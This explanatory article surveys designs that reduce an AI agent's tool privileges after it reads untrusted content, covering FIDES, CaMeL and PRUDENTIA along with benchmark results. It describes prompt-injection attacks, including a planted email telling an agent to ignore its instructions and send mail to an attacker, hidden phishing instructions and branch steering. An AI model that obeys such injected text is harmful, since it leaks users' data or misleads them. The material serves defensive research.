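# Reducing an AI agent's privileges during a session after suspicious events

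## Why an agent's privileges might change during a session

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, read a web page, edit a file or make a payment. A privilege is a tool call that the agent may make without further approval. In most deployments, the agent receives its privileges when it starts and keeps them until it finishes. In some newer security designs, the software around the agent takes tools away, or starts to require a person's approval for them, once the agent has read text from an untrusted source or something suspicious has happened. The reason is that the text a language model reads influences what it does, and agents read a lot of text that strangers wrote.

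### The agent loop

The software developer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the loop described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), an application sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model produces either a final answer, which ends the loop, or a structured request for a tool call. Because the model cannot run anything itself, the application executes the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step.

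Any reduction of an agent's privileges relies on the ordinary code that runs between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. With this code, the application can refuse a call, hold it until a person approves, or leave a tool out of the next description it sends to the model.

A model's context is the text it receives at each step, and a session is one continuous run with its accumulated context. The context joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every tool call and result so far into a single string. It grows with each step, so a sentence that entered at the second step is usually still there at the fortieth. When the context nears the limit of what the model can take in, some agents replace it with a summary, a practice that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls compaction. The summary may preserve a sentence's influence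 after the sentence itself is gone.

### How an email can take over the agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to separate instructions from data. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them.

Costa and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. An attacker's email in the mailbox tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker. The model requests a search of the mailbox, and the application runs it and adds the results to the context. The model's next input then contains the user's request and the attacker's instruction in the same string. If the model follows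 the attacker's instruction, it requests a call to the email-sending tool with the attacker's address, and the application executes the call because the user allowed the agent to send email. The attack uses the agent's own privileges, so the attacker doesn't have to break into any account.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a phishing campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which messages carried a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Common hiding places include HTML comments, invisible text and zero-width characters. The campaign's instructions could make an assistant describe the phishing email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, so that the person would open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Taking tools away from the agent protects against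 harmful tool calls, but it does not stop this kind of attack, because the harm comes from the user acting on a misleading summary.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke, which is more than most real attackers know. To succeed, an attack also had to be hidden from the user. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary and gives an otherwise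 normal report, so a user who sees only the final answer has no reason to intervene.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Attackers never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But a 2% rate still matters to anyone whose agent reads mail from strangers every day.

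### Fixed permissions and varying trust

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) call the underlying problem a trust-authorization mismatch. A conventional system checks once what a program may do and then leaves its permissions unchanged, assuming the program will behave as its code prescribes. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read, so its trustworthiness rises and falls while its permissions stay fixed. An agent that has been manipulated keeps the same access as one that hasn't. The researchers give the example of permission to read email, which an agent can use equally well to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

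They also offer a proof that fixed permissions must fail. No general procedure can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever attempt a forbidden action, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. The result is sound, but it doesn't show that fixed permissions must fail, because an application can check each tool call when it arrives and refuse the forbidden ones without predicting what the agent will do. The email example is a better argument against fixed permissions, because the harmful call in it is on the permitted list.

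Shi and colleagues propose to let an action proceed only if trust outweighs risk by a set margin:

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \ge \theta$$

The system compares the ratio $T_B T_I / R_P$ with two thresholds. $T_B$ is trust in the information the agent is working from, $T_I$ is trust in the action it plans, and $R_P$ is the damage the action could do, judged by how secret the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects spread. The agent acts alone when the ratio is above the higher threshold, and the system refuses when it is below the lower one and asks the user when it is in between. In one example, a web advertisement contains hidden text ordering a money transfer. Information trust of 0.09, action trust of 0.3 and risk of 1.0 give a ratio of 0.027, against a threshold of 1.5.

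These values are illustrative and were not measured. The thresholds matter a great deal. If trust scores run from 0 to 1, an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach the 1.5 threshold, so this system would not let the agent make a payment unattended even if the user directly and unambiguously ordered it.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether limiting an agent's tools at the start of a session would prevent attacks. Their "tool filter" has the model pick the tools it needs for the task before it sees any untrusted data. With GPT-4o, the filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. Many attacks failed because the task needed only reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools required for the task were also enough for the attack, as in the email example, where the user does want an email sent. The filter also fails when the agent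 cannot know which tools it needs until it has read something. And if a user gives the agent several tasks in one session, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 128 papers and found that current deployments lack access policies that adjust as tasks and trust change.

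### Trigger, response and restoration

Any design that changes an agent's privileges during a session has to specify which event or score triggers a reduction, what the response is, and whether and how the agent can regain its privileges.

Responses to a suspicious event differ in severity. The application can warn the user and carry on. It can remove particular tools, such as sending email, while still allowing the agent to read and draft. It can defer each risky call to a person or a more trusted system for approval. Or it can stop the session. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence of this last kind, in which a small classifier inspects every tool result and aborts the agent at the first alarm.

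Shi and colleagues propose a milder downgrade for a phone agent that, while trying to buy tickets, tapped the screen so fast that messaging and payment apps froze people's accounts. The agent would drop to an "Assist Mode" in which it could, for instance, highlight buttons for the user to press. Nobody had attacked that agent, so a trigger for reducing privileges can also be useful when an agent misjudges what to do.

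Restoring privileges gets less attention than removing them, though the email example shows why it matters. If the application removes the sending tool after the mailbox search, the agent cannot send the finished summary to the manager. The user might approve that one message after checking the address, inspect the suspicious email and declare it harmless, or start a new session without that email in its context. Security researchers call the second option endorsement, a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Each option takes someone's time. Kim and colleagues also warn that frequent approval prompts wear users down, and that many users lack the security knowledge to judge them, so they approve risky actions or reject harmless ones.

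### Exposure and suspicion

Exposure or suspicion can trigger a change in an agent's privileges. Exposure means that untrusted content has entered the agent's context, whether or not it is malicious. Suspicion means there is a sign of manipulation, which may be wrong, such as a detector's alarm or an attempted call that the application blocked.

Costa and colleagues' system restricts an agent based on its exposure to untrusted data. It labels data with its source, and while an untrusted email is in the context, the agent may not take a consequential action (one with effects that matter outside the conversation), such as sending mail to an external address. A harmless newsletter triggers the same restriction as an attack. Because the application doesn't have to judge what the text means, an attacker can't avoid the restriction through clever wording. However, the restriction applies to every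 session that includes outside mail, even though nobody is attacking in the great majority of them. Whether the manager still gets the summary depends on how the rule treats internal addresses.

Systems that reduce privileges on suspicion let the agent keep its tools until something looks wrong. Some act on a single alarm, and others add up suspicious events in a session risk score that determines which tools remain. If the detector is good, an ordinary session can run without interruption. Costa and colleagues object that a detector might catch a malicious email but cannot guarantee it, and Kim and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a detector often get past it. False alarms are also hard to avoid, because harmless email often contains instructions, such as "Please forward this to Anna."

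Using exposure as evidence also requires judgement about which sources to trust. Barracuda's phishing sample looked like internal mail because its sender and recipient addresses matched and it came from a public-sector domain. A rule that trusted internal mail based on those addresses would have let it through. Some proposals combine both kinds of evidence. In Shi and colleagues' formula, the data's origin lowers the trust score, as do signs that the model is uncertain or inconsistent.

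### What AgentDojo measures

Comparing such designs requires at least two measures, because an agent with no tools would resist every attack but complete almost no tasks. The attack success rate shows how much protection a design gives. The task completion rate, the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes correctly, shows how much the design interferes with the agent's work.

Much of the published evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own user tasks and attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace.

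| Suite | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel (flights, hotels, car rentals) | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

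That makes 629 pairs in the original release. A later version has 949, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026).

The benchmark inserts the attacker's text into placeholders in simulated emails, files and web pages. Each user task comes with a known sequence of correct tool calls, so the designers can put the attack where the agent will come across it. The standard attack poses as an important message and tells the agent to carry out the malicious task before the original one. Afterwards, fixed code inspects the state of the simulated world to check whether the agent carried out the malicious task, such as transferring money or sending an email. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might take over the judge as well. They report task completion with and without attacks. Under attack, a run counts only if the agent finishes the user's task and does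 nothing the attacker wanted.

Current models mostly resist the standard attack. In a small test on the banking suite, with 20 pairs per condition, *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that two 2026 models resisted it every time with no defence. A strict list of allowed actions could not improve on that, and it reduced task completion without attacks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard attack succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time. Adding the PIGuard detector reduced that rate to zero but also cut task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence then brought the success rate back up to 8.2%. A score of zero against the standard attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence, while the drop in completed tasks is a loss whatever the attacker does.

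One way to test permission rules separately from the model's own resistance is to assume that the attack on the model has already worked. *Bounded Agents* does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one.

AgentDojo has another weakness as a test of privileges that change over time. *AgentDyn* (2026) puts the average length of AgentDojo's tasks at about three steps, and the original benchmark does not cover sessions in which a user sets one task after another. An agent that loses its sending tool at the second of three steps has little work left to do, but the same trigger could block hours of work in a session that lasts all afternoon.

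## FIDES: removing tools once untrusted data is read

FIDES is an exposure-based system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. It uses information-flow control, a branch of computer security that tags data and tracks the tags as programs copy and combine the data. Its central rule is that a program that reads untrustworthy material should lose the power to change anything important. Operating-system researchers tried this rule decades ago, long before language models, and found that programs tend to break when they lose privileges halfway through a job.

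### The low-water-mark rule

In the 1970s the computer scientist Kenneth Biba proposed giving every program and every file an integrity level, a measure of how far one can trust it. Under Biba's low-water-mark rule, a program $s$ that reads a file $o$ drops to the file's level if that level is lower than its own:

$$i'(s) = \min\big(i(s),\, i(o)\big)$$

Here $i(s)$ and $i(o)$ are the levels of the program and the file before the read, and $i'(s)$ is the program's level afterwards. A program may modify only files at or below its current level, so a program that starts at the high level and reads a low file can no longer write to high files. Because the rule takes a minimum, later reads cannot raise the program's level. The rule also stops indirect damage, because data cannot reach a file with a higher level than the file it came from, however many programs pass it along.

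The drawback is that a program that reads a low-integrity file can lose access to its own work until it is restarted. Biba's stricter alternative blocks the read instead, so the program keeps its integrity level but never sees the file.

Tim Fraser brought the low-water-mark rule to Linux in 2000 with an add-on called LOMAC. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a version with two integrity levels. System programs and their configuration files are high, while ordinary users' files and everything that arrives over the network are low. A network server starts high and drops to low when it first reads from the network, which is also the first time an outsider could have taken it over. LOMAC cannot detect whether low-integrity data has compromised a program, so it demotes any high program that reads such data.

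Early prototypes of LOMAC broke ordinary commands. Fraser (2000) gives the example of `ps auxw | less` in a mailing-list message, *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)*. In this command, `ps` lists the running processes and sends the list through a pipe to `less`, which displays it. `ps` read some low-integrity system information and dropped to the low level. LOMAC then blocked it from writing to the pipe, which was still at the high level, so `less` displayed nothing. Fraser solved this by treating all the programs in such a chain as one, so that they drop together and can still pass data to each other.

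Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, call this problem self-revocation. Most programs can handle a refusal to open a file, but few can handle losing access to a file they already have open. They may crash or leave a half-written file behind. The researchers' system, which the Secure Systems Lab at Stony Brook University presents in *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, refuses to open a low-integrity file if reading it would make the program lose access to files it already has open, so the failure comes at a point where most programs can handle it.

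LOMAC also needed exceptions, because some legitimate programs must do what the rule forbids. For example, the program that obtains a computer's network settings reads them from a remote server and writes them into a system configuration file. LOMAC therefore keeps a short list of trusted programs that it never demotes, and Fraser concedes that LOMAC could not contain one of these programs if an attacker took it over. A separate tool lets an administrator copy a low file into the high area, presumably after checking it.

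With these compromises, LOMAC interfered little with ordinary use. Fraser once reinstalled it on the workstation of the laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to mention it, and after 11 days of light use the scientist had not noticed. An email agent is a harder case because much of its job is to read what outsiders send and then act on it, which makes it more like the network-settings program than the average desktop program.

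### Labels and joins

An agent's context corresponds to the program in Biba's model, because any data it takes in can influence every later action. Costa and colleagues attach a two-part label to every message, tool result and tool argument. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part is, in its simplest form, either public or secret, but it can also be the set of people who may read the data.

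When something derives from two pieces of data, its label is the join of their labels, which combines the restrictions of both:

$$(i_1, S_1) \sqcup (i_2, S_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; S_1 \cap S_2), \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one memo and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. This notation ranks untrusted data above trusted data, so a context's label rises as the context becomes less trustworthy. Biba's rule works the same way but with the ranking reversed, so the label falls.

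The simplest design that Costa and colleagues study is the "basic planner". A planner is the code that decides, after each message, whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. The basic planner runs the ordinary agent loop and keeps one label for the whole context. Each time a message arrives, it replaces that label with the join of the old label and the message's label:

$$\ell_{\text{context}} \leftarrow \ell_{\text{context}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{message}}$$

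Everything the model then produces, including tool call requests, takes on the label of the entire context. This rule is deliberately cautious because the planner has no precise way to follow influence through a language model. One untrusted web page therefore taints every later request, even unrelated ones. Other designs try to trace which text influenced an action. A tool's result inherits the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read, so the taint remains when data passes through a file or a database.

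Just before a tool call runs, the application checks it against two policies. One concerns consequential actions. If $\ell_f$ is the label of the call itself and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels of its arguments, a consequential call may run only if

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (T, \cdot)$$

where the dot means that the confidentiality part can be anything. The other policy concerns confidentiality. A call that would send data to a set of recipients $R$ may run only if all of them are among the data's permitted readers $S$, that is, if $R \subseteq S$.

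The confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection. An attacker's text can still choose the tool call, but the call can only send information to people already allowed to see it. On its own, the policy on consequential actions lets secret data leave the system, but only when a trusted context produced the request, which the designers take as a sign that the user intended it.

### The email example under the basic planner

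The earlier example involved an email summary for the manager and an instruction planted by an attacker. If the application marks the emails as untrusted and counts each email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, the session runs as follows under both policies.

| Step | Context label afterwards | Tool calls the policies permit |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted, public | All |
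| The model requests a mailbox search | Trusted, public | All, so the search runs |
| The application adds the emails to the context | Untrusted, readable only by the user | Only calls without consequences, such as another mailbox search |
| The model requests an email to the attacker | Unchanged | The application refuses the call |
| The model requests an email to the manager | Unchanged | The application refuses this call too |
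| The model shows the summary to the user | Unchanged | No tool call is necessary |

The confidentiality label shrinks to a single reader because it is the intersection of the emails' reader sets. The colleague and the user may read the colleague's email, and the attacker and the user may read the attacker's, so only the user may read both. The confidentiality policy alone would therefore also keep the summary from the manager, unless the manager had received every email in the search results.

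The user's own instruction fails along with the attacker's, so the agent has in effect lost its sending tool at the third step. The basic planner still lists every tool in each query to the model, but the application refuses a forbidden call when the model requests it. In the formal version of the design, a forbidden call aborts the session. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead had the application report the refusal to the model as the tool's result, so that the agent could continue with whatever actions were still allowed.

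### Keeping tools by hiding the data

FIDES avoids much of this loss by keeping untrusted text out of the context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, the application stores the data in memory under a variable name such as `#read_emails_0` and shows the model only the name. The context's label does not change, so the agent keeps its tools. The model can still pass the name as an argument in a later call, and the application replaces it with the data when the call runs.

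The application makes this decision field by field. In a list of bank transactions, it might show the model the amounts and dates, which the bank generates, but replace the subject lines, which strangers can write, with variable names. An agent that only moves data, for instance by posting three emails to a colleague on Slack, doesn't need to read the hidden text.

But a model has to read the emails to summarize them. FIDES uses an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools without ever seeing untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. In the email example, the privileged model calls the quarantined model to summarize `#read_emails_0`. The quarantined model reads the attacker's instruction but cannot send anything. The privileged model receives the name of a new variable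 that holds the summary, then requests a tool call to email the manager with that variable as the body.

The rule for consequential actions stated above would refuse to send this email, because it checks the labels of the arguments and the summary is still untrusted. For their experiments, Costa and colleagues used a weaker version that checks only the label of the call itself. Their rule for sending email was more permissive still. It allows the call if a trusted context produced it, or if every recipient may read the content and the message contains no untrusted link. The manager therefore gets the summary, but the attacker can still tamper with its content, for example by telling the quarantined model to write an empty one.

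Some tasks are harder because the next step depends on what the untrusted text says. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the emails and reveal only the answer to the privileged model. Constrained decoding forces the quarantined model's output to fit a given format, so the answer can only be yes or no. Revealing the emails themselves would raise the context's label and leave the agent no better off than with the basic planner.

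FIDES adds a data type to the label. A Boolean (yes or no) carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a fixed list carries a little more, and free text carries an unlimited amount. A policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean in a context that leads to a consequential action but still refuse untrusted free text, on the reasoning that an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit.

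But a single bit can decide whether the agent takes a consequential action. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. Anyone who can manipulate the reviews can flip the answer and cause a booking. In the calendar example, the quarantined model also extracts the date and guests from the email, so an attacker who gets a yes can choose those too. Since the join of two Booleans is still a Boolean, a context with ten revealed answers would have the same type label as a context with one. Yet an attacker could have used those ten answers to steer the agent among up to 1,024 courses of action. A policy that accepts Booleans should probably also limit how many the planner may reveal.

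Another way to keep tools available is to change a document's label. A user can endorse a document, and Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might also upgrade it from untrusted to trusted once a prompt injection detector has passed it. They warn that this could weaken the guarantee. With automatic upgrades, an exposure rule would be only as reliable as the detector.

### What explicit secrecy guarantees

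Costa and colleagues prove that an agent loop with labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible states of all the data that the tools can read and write, and let $d_1 =_L d_2$ mean that the two states agree on everything public. Let $g$ be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent has made so far. Explicit secrecy requires that for every such sequence of calls,

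$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

If the sequence of tool calls stays fixed and only the secret data changes, an outsider sees the same public data. No tool call copies a secret to a place where the outsider can read it, either directly or through intermediate files.

Holding the sequence fixed makes the property achievable but leaves a gap. The agent may choose a different sequence because of a secret, and that choice can reveal the secret. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Suppose an agent reads a confidential medical record and then calls either a tool that contacts a heart clinic or one that contacts a dentist. Anyone who can see which tool it called learns something about the patient, even if no argument contains a word of the record. The model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages, which can leak information.

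A stronger property, noninterference, would also rule out implicit flows. But Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing it on agents would essentially mean forbidding any tool that might write public data after any tool that might have read secret data. An agent that had opened one confidential file could then do hardly anything visible for the rest of the session. The weaker property they chose has precedents in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses noninterference instead. It models agents in a small formal programming language in which changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that passes a test for trust.

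The proof also assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. An agent that loads third-party tools can violate the last assumption, because whoever writes a tool's description writes part of the planner's input. *PACE* (2026) addresses deployments in which attackers have written some of these descriptions. Another defence, ACE, plans with abstract tools that it derives from the user's request alone. According to *SPA* (2026), ACE matches these to the installed tools only after it has made the plan.

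The guarantee also does not cover misleading text, as in the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed. FIDES still keeps the untrusted label on such text, so an application could mark it as untrusted on the screen or block it.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested the designs on AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They ran the attacks only against GPT-4o, using a version of the benchmark's standard attack in which the attacker knows the names of the tools. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner. Against FIDES without checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still reveal hidden text and then continue the task. Against the tool filter, which picks the agent's tools before it reads anything, 20 succeeded. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against any planner.

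That zero depends partly on manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, all in the Slack suite, and the researchers reclassified them after inspection. The scoring code counts some attacks as successful when the agent requests the forbidden call, even if the application refuses to run it. It also counts some actions that the policies deliberately allow, such as sending a Slack message that has no links and contains only what the channel's members may see.

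More importantly, the researchers based their labels on AgentDojo's own attacks. The benchmark has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one attack targets it. A score of zero therefore mainly confirms that the code enforces the rule. It is little evidence of how well FIDES would protect a company that has to decide for itself which senders, folders and database fields to trust, without knowing where the next attack will come from.

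The cost in completed tasks is more informative. The table gives the task completion rate without attacks, averaged over the four suites.

| Planner | GPT-4o, checks off | GPT-4o, checks on | o1, checks off | o1, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. These are percentage-point differences with both planners under the same policy checks, and the relative gains are about 19% and 37%. The summary also reports that the extra machinery reduces task completion by only 6.3% when the checks are off, but this figure is also in percentage points and applies only to o1. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 points, because the weaker model often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined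 model when it should have.

For someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES, the relevant comparison is between an ordinary agent with no protection and FIDES with its checks on. Task completion drops from 84% to 61% with o1 and from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o. Even with o1, the better model, FIDES loses more than a quarter of the tasks that the unprotected agent completes. That is still much better than the plain low-water-mark rule, which loses almost half.

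Completion rates differ widely from the averages in some suites. In the Slack suite, the checks cut the basic planner's completion rate with o1 from 87.6% to 17.1%, while FIDES kept 54.3%. In the travel suite, the basic planner with checks completed 75% of tasks, against 68% for FIDES. Many travel tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context, so the checks cost the basic planner little, while FIDES still had the added difficulty of handling variables. The kind of task also matters, since the right sequence of calls depends on the data the agent reads in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, but 5% of the workspace tasks.

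Most of GPT-4o's failures under FIDES were refusals that its policies are designed to produce. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment, and a rule against acting on untrusted text blocks these tasks along with attacks. Better models will still fail these tasks while the file stays untrusted, but they could complete others. In one Slack task, for example, the agent looked up the list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and the lookup made its context untrusted.

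Hiding data can also lead an agent to act on too little information. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates but not the subject lines, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without looking further. Because it had not read the untrusted subject lines, its context was still trusted, and the policy allowed the change.

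The typed answers remain largely untested because the researchers left constrained decoding out of the planner they evaluated. They considered it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), applies the same kind of labels to a different kind of planner. It addresses a weakness in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) illustrates this weakness in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using an example from the paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the address and document name, fetch the document and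 send it. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to this plan, but can get the quarantined model to return a different address, so that the document goes to the attacker.

CaMeL has the privileged model write the whole plan as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, before any tool runs. A special interpreter then runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy at each tool call. Bob's address came from the notes, so the address and anything the program derives from it are untrusted. Unless the address is already on a trusted list, the interpreter can refuse to send the document there or ask the user for approval.

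According to Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the main difference between the designs is that CaMeL produces a complete plan at the start, while FIDES chooses one action at a time with the untrusted results hidden. The FIDES planner may therefore decide mid-session to look at untrusted text, and the agent loses tools from that point on. In CaMeL, untrusted text never reaches the planning model, so the agent does not lose tools partway through a session. A particular call can still fail because of what is in its arguments, but the tool remains available to the rest of the plan.

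However, the planner has to foresee everything. This works well enough on AgentDojo, where Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans contain about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on average. They adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a login page or cookie notice may appear at any point. The plans grew to about 41 calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

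*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, notes that untrusted data can still determine which branch of a fixed plan runs, although it cannot add a new one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan contained a routine step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. The one-bit answers in FIDES have the same weakness, since the attacker can choose the answer that determines the next step.

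Neither design can safely carry out a task whose instructions are in the untrusted data, such as paying a bill by following the letter that came with it. *PACE* reports that RTBAS, another label-based design, asks the user to confirm a call when its automatic screening cannot establish that the call is safe.

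## PRUDENTIA: planning around the loss of tools

When the FIDES policies block a task, a person can still let it continue by approving the call or endorsing the untrusted text. Either step interrupts someone, and the FIDES planner does little to avoid the interruption because it has no access to the policies. It finds out that a payment needs a trusted context only when the application refuses the payment, after it has already read the text that tainted the context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES by a Microsoft team that overlaps with the FIDES team. PRUDENTIA has the policies from the start and takes them into account when it plans.

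### An agent that knows the policies

PRUDENTIA keeps the labels, hidden variables and policy checks of FIDES, but changes the model's instructions and adds a planning tool. Each tool's description now states whether calls to it need a trusted context, and the model tracks its own context's label. The system prompt explains that if the agent reveals hidden text without the user's endorsement, its context becomes permanently untrusted.

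Before revealing anything, the agent must call the planning tool and write down why it needs to see the text, why the quarantined model can't do the job, and which consequential calls it expects to make afterwards. The tool only acknowledges the note, and no code checks the reasons. Writing them out is meant to help the model notice when it doesn't need the text. The prompt also tells the agent to make whatever consequential calls it can before it reads the text. For example, an agent that has to summarize a web page and book a meeting room can book the room first, while its context is still trusted.

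All of this is only prompting, so the model can ignore it. A bad plan may waste the user's time or make the task fail, but the FIDES checks still stop a forbidden call.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

Some tasks require the agent to read untrusted text and then act on it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with ten to-do items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the agent reads the email without endorsement. Endorsing the email first keeps the context trusted, so the agent completes all ten items after that one decision.

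The prompt turns this into a rule that the agent should request endorsement if it expects to make more than one consequential call after reading, and otherwise read without it. With one call, the two options interrupt the user equally often, and with none, requesting endorsement would interrupt the user needlessly. In a sample run, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and for a password-reset link from a recent email. The agent notes that neither request needs a consequential call, reveals the calendar entries and the email without endorsement, and finishes without interrupting the user. An instruction planted in a calendar entry could not have made the agent send or change anything, though it could perhaps have made it give the user a different link.

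To approve a call, the user judges one concrete action, such as a payment to a particular account, while to endorse an email, the user certifies that its contents are trustworthy before the agent has done anything with them. Endorsement requires the user to spot an instruction that doesn't belong, which may be in invisible text, and foresee what the agent will do with the rest. One endorsement request can also cover several hidden texts and still count as a single intervention.

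Suppose the seventh item on the list comes from an attacker and tells the agent to forward a signed contract to an outside address. If the user endorses the email, the agent sends the contract without another prompt. The confidentiality policy doesn't prevent this, because PRUDENTIA, like FIDES, lets an agent with a trusted context send data to anyone. The attacker's text also stays in the context with a trusted label, where it can influence later consequential calls unrelated to the list. With approvals, the user would have seen the strange address in the seventh of ten prompts, and approving it by mistake would have released one document.

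*PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing agents' long-term memory, describes a similar failure. One careless endorsement lets text shaped by the attacker into what the agent reads and into some later tool calls without further checks. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead ties each approval to one exact call. The approval does not change any labels or authorize later calls.

PRUDENTIA has no equivalent of endorsement for confidentiality, so the user can't declare a secret document public for the rest of the session. Kolluri and colleagues left this out because whether private information should be released depends heavily on the situation, which the user can judge better one call at a time. The same argument seems to apply to endorsement, since whether it is safe to follow an emailed instruction depends on which tool the agent will use and on whose behalf.

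An endorsement is less dangerous when it covers less, as with the typed answers in FIDES. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming mail and uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The program endorses only the category, which must be one of a few fixed tags, so this approach does not work for a to-do list.

Endorsement can also happen without a person. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) require that the value being checked not influence the check. If a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post, one component works out the expected name from trusted sources without seeing the post. Ordinary code then compares the two names. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a name of their own choosing accepted. In 78 tasks where attackers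 substituted their own package, recipient or similar value, no attack succeeded. With an unprotected agent, 38.5% to 43.6% of attacks succeeded.

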